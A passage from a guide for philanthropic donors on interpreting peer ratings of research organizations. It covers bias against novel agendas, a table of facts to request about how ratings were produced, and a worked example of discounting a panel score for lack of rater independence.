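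A donor should put much less weight on the order of several good organizations. A stimulus law once let one NIH institute fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff. Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met the cutoff. This doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good, since there may have been a difference too small for the study to detect.

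Ratings of new agendas deserve the least weight. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so funders that use a simple average are less likely to support them. Wang summarizes a review of 105 studies, which found that the clearest documented effect of grant peer review was a bias against innovative work. New agendas also have no earlier results for raters to judge, so the scores depend more on the raters' worldviews.

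The discount for unfamiliar agendas applies to low scores as well as high ones, so a 3 is only weak evidence that such an agenda is bad. A donor who likes the reasoning behind the agenda could make a small grant and decide in advance what the group should be able to show after a year.

### What to request before relying on someone else's ratings

Donors often see only an average score or a list of grants. Before relying on either, they should ask whoever produced it for the following facts.

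| Request | Why it matters | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and scale | A high score may refer to quality, not to what more money would add | Treat the score as a measure of general reputation |
| Scores for every organization rated, including rejected ones | An 8 means little if the average was 7.8 | Don't use the number, only the written reasons |
| How many people rated this organization, and how the funder chose them | Small or hand-picked panels are less reliable | Count the panel as one rater |
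| Each rater's private score from before any discussion | Later agreement may come from deference | Count the panel as one rater |
| Raters' jobs, shares, grants and friendships | Ties can raise or lower scores | Ask someone with no ties to check the main claim |
| What raters read, and for how long | Some may have only skimmed a summary | Assume that they did |
| The date, and what has changed since | Staff, plans and budgets change | Ask the organization for its current plan and budget |
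| Results of the raters' earlier judgments | They show whether past scores predicted anything | Assume a correlation with impact of 0.3 or less |

One email is enough to get most of this information, since the person who ran the exercise should already have it. If raters need to stay anonymous, the funder can remove their names and describe their ties in general terms.

Missing facts about how a rating was made can greatly change how much weight it deserves. Suppose a funder says that a panel of six gave a lab 8 out of 10, in a field where the average is 5. If the six raters scored independently and each had a reliability of 0.2, their average has a reliability of 0.6, so the lab's expected merit is 1.8 points above the field's average. If the funder can't say whether the raters scored independently, a donor should count them as one rater, which lowers the lab's expected merit to 0.6 points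 above average.

A donor in that position can still use the rating to decide which organizations to look at first. That may be enough for a small grant, but for a large one the donor should also pay someone with no ties to the lab to check its most important claim.
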